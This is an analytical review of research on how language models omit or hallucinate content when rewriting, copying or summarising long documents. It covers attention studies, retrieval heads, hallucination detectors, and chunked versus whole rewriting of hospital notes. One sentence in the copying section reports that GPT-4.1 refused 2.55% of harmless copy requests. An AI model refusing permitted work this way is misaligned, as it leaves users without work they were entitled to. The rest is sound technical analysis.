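Dangal and Shakya also say that the rate of attention decline does not predict how well a model picks out the right name, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They gave the models four sentences about invented names and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84% of the time, LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5% and GPT-2 10%. The model with the slowest decline did best and the one with the fastest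 did worst, as one would expect if the decline mattered. OPT-1.3B's results at different distances support their view better, because its success rate rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its average attention fell. Even that is uncertain, because the longer distances also put more space between the competing facts.

### How attention shifts as the output grows

A growing output dilutes attention to the source anyway, as *AggTruth* (2025) also points out. A recorded fall in that attention is therefore unsurprising unless it is larger than dilution alone would produce.

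*Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (2026) measured a model's attention as it listed the data in images of charts. Over the course of the output, attention to the image fell and attention to the model's own text rose in all 50 real charts. Attention to the image also fell relative to attention to the written instructions in 38 of the 50. The image and the instructions both stay the same size, so dilution by the growing output alone should have reduced attention to both by the same proportion.

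The study also included synthetic scatter plots where the output broke down partway through. Around the start of the breakdown, attention to the image was 5.8 percentage points lower for faulty points than for the points just before them. Comparing neighbouring points removes much of the effect of the general decline in attention. However, attention did not identify individual errors, and a fault in reading images may not occur with text.

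For text, the closest measurements come from summaries. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in up to 30% of the source's length. They compared attention during the first, middle and last sentences in two of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they report nearly four times as much attention for the last sentence as for the other two, which they interpret as a shift towards the model's own text. Mistral-7B showed no such shift. Llama's summaries also became less faithful towards the end, while Mistral's long summaries mostly did not. This pattern fits attention degeneration, but the two models could differ in many other ways that might explain it.

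Mistral-7B is a decoder-only model, so if it can write a long summary without this shift, the decoder-only design does not make the shift inevitable.

Few researchers have recorded attention in both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. Zhang and colleagues compared the two and found that the encoder-decoder's output tokens always attended to some subset of the input, and that this subset changed little as the output grew. This stability might protect the source from competition for attention, but it is not obviously good for rephrasing, because a model has to move through the source as it writes.

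A more direct approach is to measure the source's influence on the model's predictions. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) scored the same fixed text under different prompts and found that the prompt's influence faded as the text accumulated. The model could have been becoming less able to use the prompt, or the text so far could have made the next words easier to predict. The result may not apply to faithful rewriting, which keeps needing new content from the source.

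### Why a low attention weight proves little

A low average attention weight can hide a head that attends strongly to the relevant source token. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. If one of them puts 90% of its attention on the "40" in "40 passengers" and the rest put none there, the average weight on that token is 0.09%. Averages are also not comparable between Dangal and Shakya, who include every layer, and *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026), which uses only the last one.

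Information can also reach the output indirectly. In one layer, the full stop after a sentence may take in some of the sentence's content, which the model can then get from the full stop in a later layer. The original words then receive little attention even though the model is using them. Dangal and Shakya found some support for this when they inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, whereas the same number of random words lowered it by 0.029. However, they inserted the random words at random positions, so position may explain part of the difference.

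High attention doesn't guarantee a correct output either. The model computes its attention weights before the program picks the next token. If "40" has a probability of 90% and "60" has 10%, the program will sometimes pick "60", and the weights at that step are the same whichever token it picks.

Another problem with correlations is that the cause can run either way. In *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-2 Large, with 762 million parameters, to write a sentence that used every word in a short list. It left out about a quarter of the words. The highest attention to a word averaged 0.434 if the word appeared in the sentence and 0.376 if it did not. Too little attention may have caused the omissions, but writing about something may also increase the model's attention to it.

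An intervention avoids this problem because it changes one part of the model and keeps the inputs the same. Dong and colleagues also adjusted attention while GPT-2 Large continued five-sentence stories. The share of sentences that exactly repeated the previous one fell from 35% to 17%. Changing attention therefore changed the output, although the task had no source text for the model to stay faithful to.

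### Heads that copy from the source

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that fetch facts from a long text. They planted an unrelated sentence in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked models from four families a question that only this sentence answered. A head copies a token if it gives that token in the planted sentence its highest attention weight just as the model writes the same token. Its retrieval score is

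retrieval score = planted tokens that the head copies ÷ all planted tokens

A score of 0.9 for a ten-token sentence means that the head copied nine of the tokens. Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model and found that only about 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1. They call these retrieval heads.

They then disabled the heads, starting with the strongest. With about 50 disabled, roughly 5% of the total, every model's score on the planted-sentence test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. In one example, the planted sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead. Disabling more retrieval heads can therefore turn an omission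 into a hallucination.

Retrieval heads also failed in models that Wu and colleagues had not altered. When a model hallucinated, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information. When it answered with the wrong part of the text, the heads were active but attended to the wrong place. In a test closer to ordinary use, disabling retrieval heads in Mistral-7B lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by 9.2% in one setting and 23.1% in another.

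The retrieval score counts only exact copying, but a rewrite is supposed to change the wording, so these heads probably matter most for the names, dates and numbers that a good rewrite keeps. In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether they also matter when the wording changes. They disabled heads in Llama-3-8B and had it summarise 1,000 BBC articles. They also had it answer questions about passages in which the original answer had been replaced with a different name, so that only the passage could supply the expected answer. Higher scores are better in both tests.

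| Heads disabled | Summary consistency, retrieval heads | Summary consistency, random heads | Altered passages, retrieval heads | Altered passages, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| 10 | 36.6 | 44.5 | 42.9 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 26.0 | 32.3 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| 100 | 17.1 | 28.5 | 39.0 | 54.7 |

On altered passages, disabling ten retrieval heads, about 1% of the total, lowered the score by nearly 18 points, while disabling ten random heads did not lower it. The evidence for summaries is weaker because scores varied widely depending on which random heads were disabled. With 50 random heads disabled, the standard deviation was 14.7 points, more than twice the gap in scores between disabling random heads and disabling retrieval heads.

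When Gema and colleagues disabled ten retrieval heads, the factual consistency of the model's summaries dropped by 11 points, but their overlap with the reference summaries rose slightly, from 19.9 to 20.5. A model's summaries can therefore become much less faithful to the source without scoring lower on overlap, a common measure of quality.

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) argues that a fixed list of retrieval heads leaves out how their roles change while the model writes. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) used models with their retrieval heads disabled as negative examples in training, which improved long-context performance in four models. The damage from disabling these heads and the improvement from this training both suggest that the heads help models use a source, but neither shows that they work less well when the source is longer.

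### Detecting hallucinations from attention

If models hallucinate when they neglect the source, their attention should give them away. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built a detector on this idea. For each head in Llama-2-7B, they calculated

lookback ratio = average weight per source token ÷ (average weight per source token + average weight per output token)

The ratio uses per-token averages, so it avoids the simplest kind of dilution. Uniform attention would give a ratio of 0.5 at any output length.

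A simple classifier was trained on the ratios from all 1,024 heads, using passages that GPT-4o had labelled as faithful or hallucinated. When trained on question answering, it scored 85.3 on news summaries, and when trained on summaries, it scored 82.0 on question answering. The score is the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random faithful passage above a random hallucinated one, so guessing would score 50. These scores are for passages whose boundaries GPT-4o had already marked. When the classifier instead judged every stretch of eight tokens, it scored only about 66.

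Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to guide the model's writing. The model produced eight candidates for each stretch of eight tokens, and the detector chose the one least likely to be a hallucination. The number of summaries with a hallucination fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. The improvement shows that attention carries useful information about errors, but not that neglecting the source caused them. A text-only checker trained on far more data chose between candidates equally well.

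Individual heads differed in whether faithful text went with more attention to the source or to the model's own output. The classifier needed both kinds of head to work well. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the second kind keeps the output consistent with itself, which a long rewrite also needs. Detectors still rely on the general pattern, and *LEMON* (2026), which monitors attention in models new to the detector, describes a low ratio as a sign of possible hallucination.

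### When stored knowledge competes with the source

A model also stores knowledge from training in its parameters. When a rewrite adds that the Danube flows into the Black Sea, the claim probably comes from this stored knowledge, much of which seems to be in the feed-forward layers. These layers process each token's vector separately after attention has combined information from different tokens.

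In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much the source text and the model's stored knowledge each influenced the output of Llama-2-7B. The model answered questions, summarised news and turned data into text, and human annotators had marked its hallucinations. To measure the source's influence, the researchers took the 10% of source tokens that an attention head attended to most and measured how closely their vectors matched the vector of the token being written. To measure the influence of stored knowledge, they measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's predictions.

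In 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads, the source score was lower for responses with hallucinations. The later feed-forward layers also changed the predictions more in those responses. The lower source scores partly follow from how the score is defined, since unsupported text is likely to resemble the source less, whatever caused the hallucination.

Sun and colleagues then replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the model's ability to predict faithful responses more than similar changes to other heads and layers did. The researchers did not count hallucinations in this test, and a tenfold increase is far larger than is likely in normal use. In another experiment, they strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward layers whenever a hallucination seemed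 likely. GPT-4o judged the resulting responses somewhat more truthful.

Sun and colleagues' most important finding for attention degeneration comes from a smaller check, in which they asked GPT-4o whether the passage that received the most attention in hallucinated responses was the one relevant to the error. It was in 77.5% of cases, so most of these errors seem to have happened after the model had found the right passage. Sun and colleagues suggest that later processing lost or suppressed the information the attention heads had retrieved.

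Gema and colleagues also tested a method that runs the same model with and without the source and favours the tokens that the source makes more likely. This raised Llama-3-8B's summary consistency from 47.6 to 67.2 and its score on altered passages from 60.6 to 74.2. The method leaves the attention weights for a given text unchanged, so much of the necessary information must already have reached the model's predictions but influenced them too little.

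These sources were short, which makes the right passage relatively easy to find. In a long document, failing to find it might cause a larger share of the errors, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

### From a longer source to a false claim

No study of a rewriting task has followed the whole chain from a longer source to weaker use of that source to a false claim. The experiments that disable attention heads support the last step, since a model that cannot retrieve facts will omit or invent them. Wu and colleagues used texts of up to 50,000 tokens, but they averaged each head's score over all lengths, which hides any decline in longer texts. Yang and colleagues varied the length of the source but compared attention at different points in the output. The overall faithfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's long summaries showed no downward trend as sources got longer, at 83.3% for 1,000-token sources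 and 86.8% for 8,000-token ones.

The transaction-log experiment by Bansal and colleagues comes closest to measuring this problem, because it linked a longer source to both weaker attention and lower accuracy. But the model was searching a log for one error, not restating a whole document. The experiment also did not include an encoder-decoder for comparison, so it cannot show whether the decoder-only design was responsible.

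## Rewriting whole documents compared with rewriting them in pieces

When a language model rewrites a long document in one pass, it may leave out much of the content. Splitting the document into short passages and rewriting each one separately preserves more, but the model also invents more claims. The best evidence for both effects comes from Liu and colleagues, who had the same models rewrite the same hospital notes both ways. Models also lose track of their position in the text when they align or copy long texts, though several tests of this suggest causes other than the decoder-only design.

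### Rewriting 4.6 million hospital notes

The notes came from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two databases of real hospital records that omit names and dates. Without duplicates, the collection had 4.6 million notes and 1.4 billion words, or about 300 words per note. It included short radiology reports as well as discharge summaries, which describe a whole hospital stay and can run to thousands of words.

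Three open, decoder-only models rewrote the notes: Meta's Llama-3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Mistral-v0.3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with about 7 billion each. All three are small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, which matters when the records are private. Their instruction was to write "a diverse paraphrase" in the high-quality English of medical professionals.

In whole-document rewriting, the model received the full note. In chunked rewriting, a program cut the note into chunks of about 150 words without splitting sentences, and the model rewrote each chunk without seeing the others. The average note had 2.3 chunks. Developers who rephrase web pages for training data use a similar method, in one case limiting each passage to about 300 tokens.

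Chunking made the rewrites longer. Llama's rewrites averaged 260 words from whole notes and 482 from chunks, which was much longer than the originals. Mistral's average rose from 289 to 376 words, and Qwen's from 263 to 315.

### Whole notes lose content, and chunks add inventions

Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 check the rewrites of 25 notes, including five discharge summaries of more than 2,000 words. They also checked the chunked rewrites, but only for those five summaries. They left Qwen out of this part.

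| Model and method | Notes | Factual precision | Factual recall | Average claims per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, whole notes | All 25 | 90.3% | 58.7% | 68 |
| Llama, whole notes | 5 long | 90.4% | 30.9% | 101 |
| Llama, chunks | 5 long | 86.8% | 79.4% | 297 |
| Mistral, whole notes | All 25 | 97.2% | 81.2% | 105 |
| Mistral, whole notes | 5 long | 95.9% | 71.9% | 186 |
| Mistral, chunks | 5 long | 93.8% | 77.9% | 251 |

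The 25 notes include the five long ones, so the first row for each model understates the effect of length. If every note counts equally in the averages, recall on the other 20 notes was about 66% for Llama and 84% for Mistral. On the long notes, it was 35 points lower for Llama and 12 points lower for Mistral. Precision hardly changed. Llama's was about 90% on both groups, and Mistral's was less than two points lower on the long notes.

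In this study, then, length mainly increased omission, and chunking increased hallucination.

Rewriting in chunks added more unsupported claims than the drop in precision alone would produce. Llama's rewrite of a whole long note had 101 claims at 90.4% precision, so about 10 were unsupported. Its chunked rewrite had 297 claims at 86.8% precision, so about 39 were unsupported. Most of that increase came from the greater number of claims, since 297 claims at the original precision would have included about 29 unsupported ones. For Mistral, the number of unsupported claims rose from about 8 to about 16. These counts are approximate because the table gives averages over several notes, and notes with many claims may have differed in precision from the rest.

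The same arithmetic gives about 91 supported claims in Llama's rewrite of a whole long note and 258 in its chunked rewrite. Chunking therefore added five or six supported claims for each additional unsupported one (about seven for Mistral). F1 is higher with chunking for both models, but it counts an invented drug and a missing drug as equally bad, and a doctor may consider one worse than the other.

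In the comparison between short and long notes, the long notes were all discharge summaries while the short ones included ten radiology reports, so some of the lost recall may come from the kind of note rather than its length. The comparison between whole notes and chunks avoids this problem by using the same five notes for both, but five notes are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

### Why the models left so much out

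Mistral kept 72% of the claims in the long notes and Llama kept 31%, although the two models have the same basic design and are nearly the same size. The gap is therefore more likely to come from differences in training, and a decoder-only model doesn't inevitably lose two-thirds of a long document.

Attention degeneration is also an awkward explanation for Llama's result. It predicts trouble when the output is long compared with the source, but Llama wrote short rewrites of the long notes. They had only about 1.7 times as many claims as its rewrites of the other 20 notes. With so little output to compete for attention, the source should have kept most of it. (Weakening attention could still have made Llama stop early, but Liu and colleagues did not measure attention.)

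Llama may have summarised the long notes instead of paraphrasing them. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that training a model to be helpful and concise may push it towards summarising long material, even when the user wants all of it. The instruction in the clinical study may have encouraged this, because it called the text "the following paragraph", which describes a 150-word chunk much better than a 2,000-word discharge summary. Liu and colleagues tried five other instructions, which greatly changed the wording of the rewrites but had little effect on predictions made from them. All five also called the text a paragraph. An instruction to keep every detail of a long note might have produced better recall.

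### Why a chunk without its surroundings invites invention

Liu and colleagues attribute many of the added hallucinations to missing context. The information the model needs is in another chunk, so it writes something plausible. Suppose a program cuts the ferry passage so that the last chunk reads only "A local cooperative has owned it since 1987." Nothing in that chunk identifies "it". The model could keep the vague wording, but a request for polished prose makes a guess such as "the building" or "the business" more likely.

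Clinical notes rely on headings and shorthand, so a single chunk often lacks context the model needs. If the heading of a list of numbers is in the previous chunk, the model may have to guess whether the numbers are blood pressures or pulse rates. The checker saw the full note, so guesses that happened to be right did not lower precision.

Llama may also have invented more because it expanded its chunks, from about 150 words to 206 on average. Mistral's rewritten chunks averaged 160 words, and its precision fell by 2.1 points, compared with 3.6 for Llama. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but two models are not enough to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues did not vary chunk length or where the cuts fell, and did not try giving the model the earlier chunks as background.

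### What the errors looked like

One of the researchers, who has a background in medical informatics, examined claims that the checker had rejected. The paper lists 20 of them.

| Kind of error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted context | 9 | A physical therapist cleared the patient to leave, but the rewrite credits occupational therapy |
| Wrong measurement | 3 | A blood pressure of 142 becomes a breathing rate of 142 per minute |
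| Confused timing | 3 | A current smoker becomes a former smoker |
| Invented claim | 3 | A laboratory test related to iron becomes treatment with iron |
| No error | 2 | The patient presented with fever |

The counts are only a rough guide because these examples are not a random sample, though Liu and colleagues also describe misinterpretation as the main kind of error overall. The checker wrongly flagged the two correct claims, so true precision may be somewhat higher than the scores in the table.

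Most of these errors distort something in the note. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama-2-7B, which had usually attended to the right passage when it hallucinated. Some of the inventions may be peculiar to this dataset, however, because its notes have blanks that ordinary documents don't. In one rewrite, "Mr. John Doe" filled the blank where the database had removed the patient's real name.

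A separate comparison of medical terms, which did not use Gemini, found that the rewrites tended to drop terms for medical devices and spaces in the body, and to add more general terms, such as those for natural processes and clinical attributes. A rewrite can therefore become vaguer without saying anything false.

### Diagnosis codes as a test of lost detail

The fact-checking covered few notes and depended on a model's judgment. Liu and colleagues also ran a much larger test that avoids both problems. Hospitals assign standard ICD-10 codes to each patient's stay. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which of nearly 8,000 codes applied, using the discharge summaries of 122,278 patients. They trained and tested it on the original notes, and separately on each set of rewrites. If a rewrite drops a secondary illness, the classifier is unlikely to predict its code.

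| Notes used for training and testing | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-note rewrites | 45.8 | 52.2 | 45.2 |
| Chunked rewrites | 53.9 | 54.9 | 51.9 |

*F1 over all code assignments. The original notes scored 56.4.*

Rewriting whole notes lowered the score by 4 to 11 points (the paper's text gives 4% to 10%). Chunking recovered 60% to 76% of the loss, depending on the model. At least for this task, the benefit of keeping more detail outweighed the harm from the extra hallucinations in chunked rewrites.

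The classifier was trained and tested on rewrites in the same style, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the fall. This makes the coding test the strongest evidence that whole-document rewriting loses details, although it cannot be used to measure how many.

Rewriting the notes kept scores within the margin of error of the originals on three other predictions: whether a patient would die in hospital, whether the patient would return within 30 days, and which billing group the stay belonged to. The predictions of death and return were also about as fair across groups of patients by age, gender and ethnicity. These tasks depend on the patient's general condition, which is still clear when many details are lost. Testing the rewrites only on such tasks would therefore not reveal that important details were missing.

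Over the five rounds of rewriting, predictions of return to hospital stayed stable. Diagnosis coding got steadily worse, sometimes by a large margin, but it never collapsed. After the first round, the original note was no longer in the model's input, so the model could not restore details it had dropped.

The rewrites were more useful as an addition to the real notes than as a replacement. When the researchers added Mistral's chunked rewrites to the original training notes and tested the classifier on real notes, its overall score rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.0. Its score on 391 rare codes, each of which appeared only ten times in the data, rose from 3.6 to 10.4, which is still poor. The classifier had seen each rare case in a second wording, and the original notes still contained whatever the rewrites had lost.

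The study is limited by its main models, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Two other models, Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters and the larger Mixtral, got similar coding scores of 53.7 and 54.8, but they rewrote only chunks, so their results do not show how much they would lose from whole notes. The program also picked tokens with some randomness, which can cause errors at any length. Because the study had no encoder-decoder model for comparison, it can show that whole-document rewriting loses content but not that the decoder-only design is responsible.

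### Matching long translations to their originals

A more recent model had trouble with whole documents on a related task. Metzger (2026), in *When Do Agents Help?*, gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ten Buddhist discourses in Pāli, an ancient Indian language, with their English translations. The longest translation had about 6,600 words. Human editors had already divided the Pāli into short segments, and the model had to copy out the English for each one. A segment counted as correct only if the English matched the editors' choice exactly, apart from punctuation at the boundaries.

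| Method | Whole documents | Pieces of about 850 words |
|---|---|---|
| One direct request | 71.5% | 93.4% |
| Agent that can run code and check its work | 84.3% | 93.5% |
| Agent with a second model as reviewer | 92.1% | 93.6% |

The three methods differed mainly on the three longest discourses. On one of these discourses, the model given the direct request got 161 of 329 segments right when it worked on the whole text and 308 when it worked on pieces.

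The task resembles rewriting because the model works through a long source and produces an output that grows with it. But the model does not reword anything, and its errors often consist of putting text in the wrong place. In one discourse, the agent shifted the English of 63 consecutive segments by one position, and all 63 counted as wrong although it had invented nothing. The direct request's error rate, 28.5% of segments, is therefore not a hallucination rate.

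Besides being shorter, the pieces were easier in other ways. Metzger used the editors' answer to find the English for each piece, so every piece included the right text. The pieces also left out translator's notes that belonged to distant parts of the discourse. Metzger says that the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

With the same model doing the alignment, the reviewed agent scored 92.1% on whole documents, nearly as high as with pieces. The model could therefore do the task on a long document, but it could not reliably produce the whole answer in one pass.

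### Copying long texts word for word

Copying is easier to score than paraphrasing, because a program can compare the output directly with the source. A copying task is also less likely to prompt a model to condense. If models still lose content when they copy long texts, a tendency to summarise cannot fully explain the loss.

In an experiment in *Context Rot* (2025), a report from the search software company Chroma, models had to copy a line of 25 to 10,000 words. The line repeated one word, such as "apple", except for a single different word, such as "apples". Every model tested, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied less accurately as the line got longer. Models were most likely to put the different word in the right place if it came near the beginning.

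Some models kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and others stopped too soon. Most Gemini models sometimes added words that were not in the source, typically from about 500 to 750 words onwards. While copying a 5,000-word line of "golden", Qwen3-8B started writing about needing a break and perhaps going to the beach. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of requests, and Chroma left refusals out of the accuracy scores.

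As with any full rewrite, the experiment cannot separate the effect of source length from that of output length. Its text is also very unusual, because a model partway through 10,000 copies of the same word cannot tell its position from the nearby words, whereas a real document has different words at almost every point.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this problem of keeping one's place by asking GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols, such as 0 and 1. The strings were 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. The share of perfect copies fell as the strings grew, often to well below 50%. Some of that fall occurs because longer strings have more chances for error, an effect that also distorts document-level hallucination rates. A model that got 0.1% of symbols wrong at every length would copy 88% of 128-symbol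 strings perfectly but only 2% of 4,000-symbol strings.

Repetition also made strings harder to copy when all of them were 1,000 symbols long. Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two ways to copy. A model can copy by position, taking the 500th symbol of the source for the 500th symbol of the copy. Or it can copy by context, looking in the source for the last few symbols it wrote and copying whatever comes next. The second method fails if the same few symbols occur in several places. Attention in small models trained to copy showed a mixture of the two methods.

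They then changed how a model represents position, so that each token is numbered by its line and its place in that line. If the source and the copy are on separate lines, each token in the copy has the same place number as its original. One-layer models with this numbering, trained on strings of up to 100 symbols, perfectly copied strings 1,000 times that length. A language model with this numbering and 1.4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on copying, was nearly perfect on one kind of string that the frontier models often got wrong. Qwen3-8B, which uses ordinary numbering, still failed after fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The modified models are still decoder-only, so these copying failures come from how models keep track of position, not from the decoder-only design itself.

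Guo and colleagues found that frontier models copied random strings almost flawlessly (*Copying Under Repetition*, 2026, cited in Kutomanov, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, 2026). But when Qwen3.5 had to copy 300 identical characters, it wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than such strings, so these results probably exaggerate the difficulty of rewriting it.

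Even so, copying from real documents is not always reliable. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find and reproduce passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro returned exactly the right text for 56% of the contract requests. Some failures came from choosing the wrong passage or misjudging where it ended, so the figure doesn't measure copying alone. The study compared kinds of text rather than lengths, but it does show that training can correct much of the weakness. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's score on contracts from 16% to 96%. Before fine-tuning, when this model wrote a wrong token in the middle of a passage, the right token was usually the second most likely by a small margin, so the source was influencing the prediction, but not quite enough.

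### Losing the place while making changes

A rewrite requires the model to change some words and keep others. Kutomanov tested this with texts made of random words and a list of rules that each replaced one word with another. Seven models, mostly low-cost ones from OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA, had to write out the whole text with the replacements made. Kutomanov aligned each answer with the correct one to tell whether a model had lost its place, made a wrong replacement, or changed a word it should have left alone.

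All seven models lost their place more often later in the answer. The text's total length had a less consistent effect. Five models did worse on longer texts, one hardly changed, and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better. Few experiments separate the effect of position in the answer from that of total length, and attention degeneration predicts only the effect of position.

Other explanations also fit the decline. If a model stops early, every remaining word counts as missing, so losses are concentrated at the end regardless of why it stopped. In an earlier set of 2,958 requests to GPT-4o mini, 423 answers broke off before the end and 351 skipped part of the text. Early errors can also lead to later ones. Kutomanov cites a 2026 study by Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv of long answers from more than 50 models. In that study, when 15% of the answer up to a given point was wrong, only about half of what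 followed was right.

The kinds of failure are similar to those in the hospital notes. Most of GPT-4o mini's failures came from losing its place in the text. When it kept its place, it made the right replacement about 95% of the time and wrongly applied a rule to fewer than 1% of the other words. These tests were designed to push the models until their answers broke down, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

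Code translation is a more practical example, since a translated program should keep all of the original's functions. In *LLMigrate*, a 2025 study that Kutomanov also cites, GPT-4o translated programs from C to Rust. It left out substantial parts of 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of excerpts of about 700 lines. Longer excerpts have more places for an omission, but unless the short excerpts averaged fewer than about 20 lines, GPT-4o also left out more per line in the long ones.

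## Summaries and answers drawn from long documents

Researchers can use summaries and answers to study the effects of source length and output length separately, which is harder in a full rewrite because the two lengths rise together. A model can condense the same report into 150 words or 1,500, and it can answer a question about 200,000 tokens of text in one sentence. Researchers have also tested summarization and question answering far more often than rewriting.

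Results from summarization and question answering apply only partly to rephrasing. A summary leaves content out by design, so its factual precision is relevant to rephrasing but its recall is not. Question answering tests whether a model can find one passage among many, which is easier than restating all of them.

### Errors near the end of a summary

Yang and colleagues asked four models for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of up to 2,000 words for the longest Wikipedia texts. The models usually wrote less than that. Their long summaries of 7,000-token sources averaged 751 to 925 words.

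The researchers split each sentence into atomic facts and had an automatic checker score how well the source supported each one. They then compared the last fifth of each summary with the first four fifths.

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.8 | 0.7 |

*Drop in faithfulness in the last fifth, in percentage points, averaged over eight source lengths*

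Llama's long summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports also got worse at the end, at every source length. (The paper prints one set of results for long summaries under both Llama's name and GPT-4o mini's, but the two sets it contains show almost the same drop.)

By this measure, the problem was more severe in long summaries for only two models, although Yang and colleagues describe it as more severe there. In Mistral's long summaries, the drop almost disappeared.

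Attention degeneration does not easily explain the results for short summaries. Summaries of 7,000-token sources averaged 153 to 285 words, so under uniform attention the source would still have received about 95% of the attention at the end of the summary. Yet the last fifth of these summaries scored 4 to 13 points lower than the rest. If the model's own text were drawing attention away from the source, the drop should have been much smaller in short summaries than in long ones.

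Summaries of several documents at once show a similar pattern. In *From Single to Multi*, Belém, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) asked five models to summarise the information on a given topic in a set of news articles or conversations. On average, up to 75% of the content in the summaries was hallucinated, and hallucinations were more likely towards the end. When the topic was absent from the documents, GPT-4o still wrote a summary 44% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 79% of the time.

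The 75% figure is a poor guide to error rates in rewriting. Belém and colleagues had people examine more than 700 of the models' points, and most of the errors were failures to follow the instructions or points that were too generic. A model that rewrites one document does not have to decide what is on topic, so it has fewer chances to fail to follow the instructions.

### Why the end might be worse

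At least for news, the task itself does not explain the decline toward the end of summaries. To test whether summaries naturally end with less important material that is harder to state accurately, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles of about 2,000 tokens. The human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered, while Llama's fell below 0.6 out of 1 in the final segment.

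The checker may account for some of the low scores for closing sentences. It compared each fact with one source sentence at a time and kept the best match, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several parts of the source could score low because no single sentence supports it. Models often end with such generalisations, but the generic points that Belém and colleagues found suggest that some of them really are unsupported.

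The position of the material in the source could also matter. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, found that models follow the source's order more closely than people do, so the end of a model's summary is likely to cover the end of the document. An error there could come from how much the model has already written or from the material's position in the source. These two causes are even harder to separate in a full rewrite, which normally keeps the source's order throughout.

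Yang and colleagues tried four remedies on 7,000-token sources.

| Method | First four fifths | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Summarising pieces of 2,048 tokens, then merging | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Attending to only part of the input (MInference) | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| A version of Llama trained to write long texts (LongWriter) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Favouring tokens that the source makes more likely (AdaCAD) | 0.80 | 0.64 |

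*Faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1*

AdaCAD, which strengthens the source's influence on each prediction, improved everything except the end. Summarising in pieces worked best, whereas chunking lowered precision for hospital notes. Chunk size may explain the difference. The chunks in the hospital study were only about 150 words long, while pieces of 2,048 tokens are roughly ten times longer and much less likely to lack the context the model needs. Chunks of that size might also reduce invention in rewrites, but the two tasks differ too much for this comparison to establish it.

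### Whether longer sources make summaries less faithful

The overall faithfulness of Llama's long summaries did not decline as sources grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A comparison of newer models suggests that faithfulness does decline as sources get longer. Liu, Whitehouse and their co-authors compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two large open models. One of their five datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with news articles about them. They sorted the papers into thirds by length and had the same five models score each summary from 1 to 5, excluding each model's scores for its own summaries.

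| Length of the paper | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.26 | 0.18 | −0.03 |
| Middle third | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Longest third | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

*Lead of the human summaries over the average of the five models, in points*

Humans' lead over the models in faithfulness more than doubled. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens per summary, so the length of the source is a more likely cause than the length of the output.

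However, the scores are differences, so the lead could have grown because the human articles about long papers were better. The lead also grew on every criterion, including coherence and conciseness, which suggests that the judges preferred the human articles about long papers more broadly. Another reason for caution is that the judges were language models, which had to read the same long papers to assess faithfulness.

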